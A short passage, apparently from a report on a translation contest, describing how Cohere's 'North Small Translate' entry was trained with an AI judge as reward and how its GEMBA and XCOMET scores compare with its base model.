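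Developers still rely on automatic scores while building their entries. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry from the AI company Cohere; the paper's lead author also organises the contest. The team trained the model with an AI judge as the reward, but did not use minimum Bayes risk decoding. The training improved some scores, especially for preserving the meaning of the source text, but made translations worse in a few languages with little training data, which the team attributes to the judge's weakness in those languages. The average score went from 80.1% to 80.0%, and a short final round of training aimed at the remaining problems raised it to 81.8%.

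Those scores came from GEMBA-ESA, which Cohere had also used to select training data. On texts from the 2026 contest, the finished model scored 83.6 on GEMBA, compared with 76.5 for Command A+, the model it builds on. On XCOMET, it scored 80.6 and Command A+ scored 81.0. The XCOMET figures come from an older set of texts, so the difference in texts, as well as in metrics, may explain why the model gained seven points on GEMBA but lost slightly on XCOMET.
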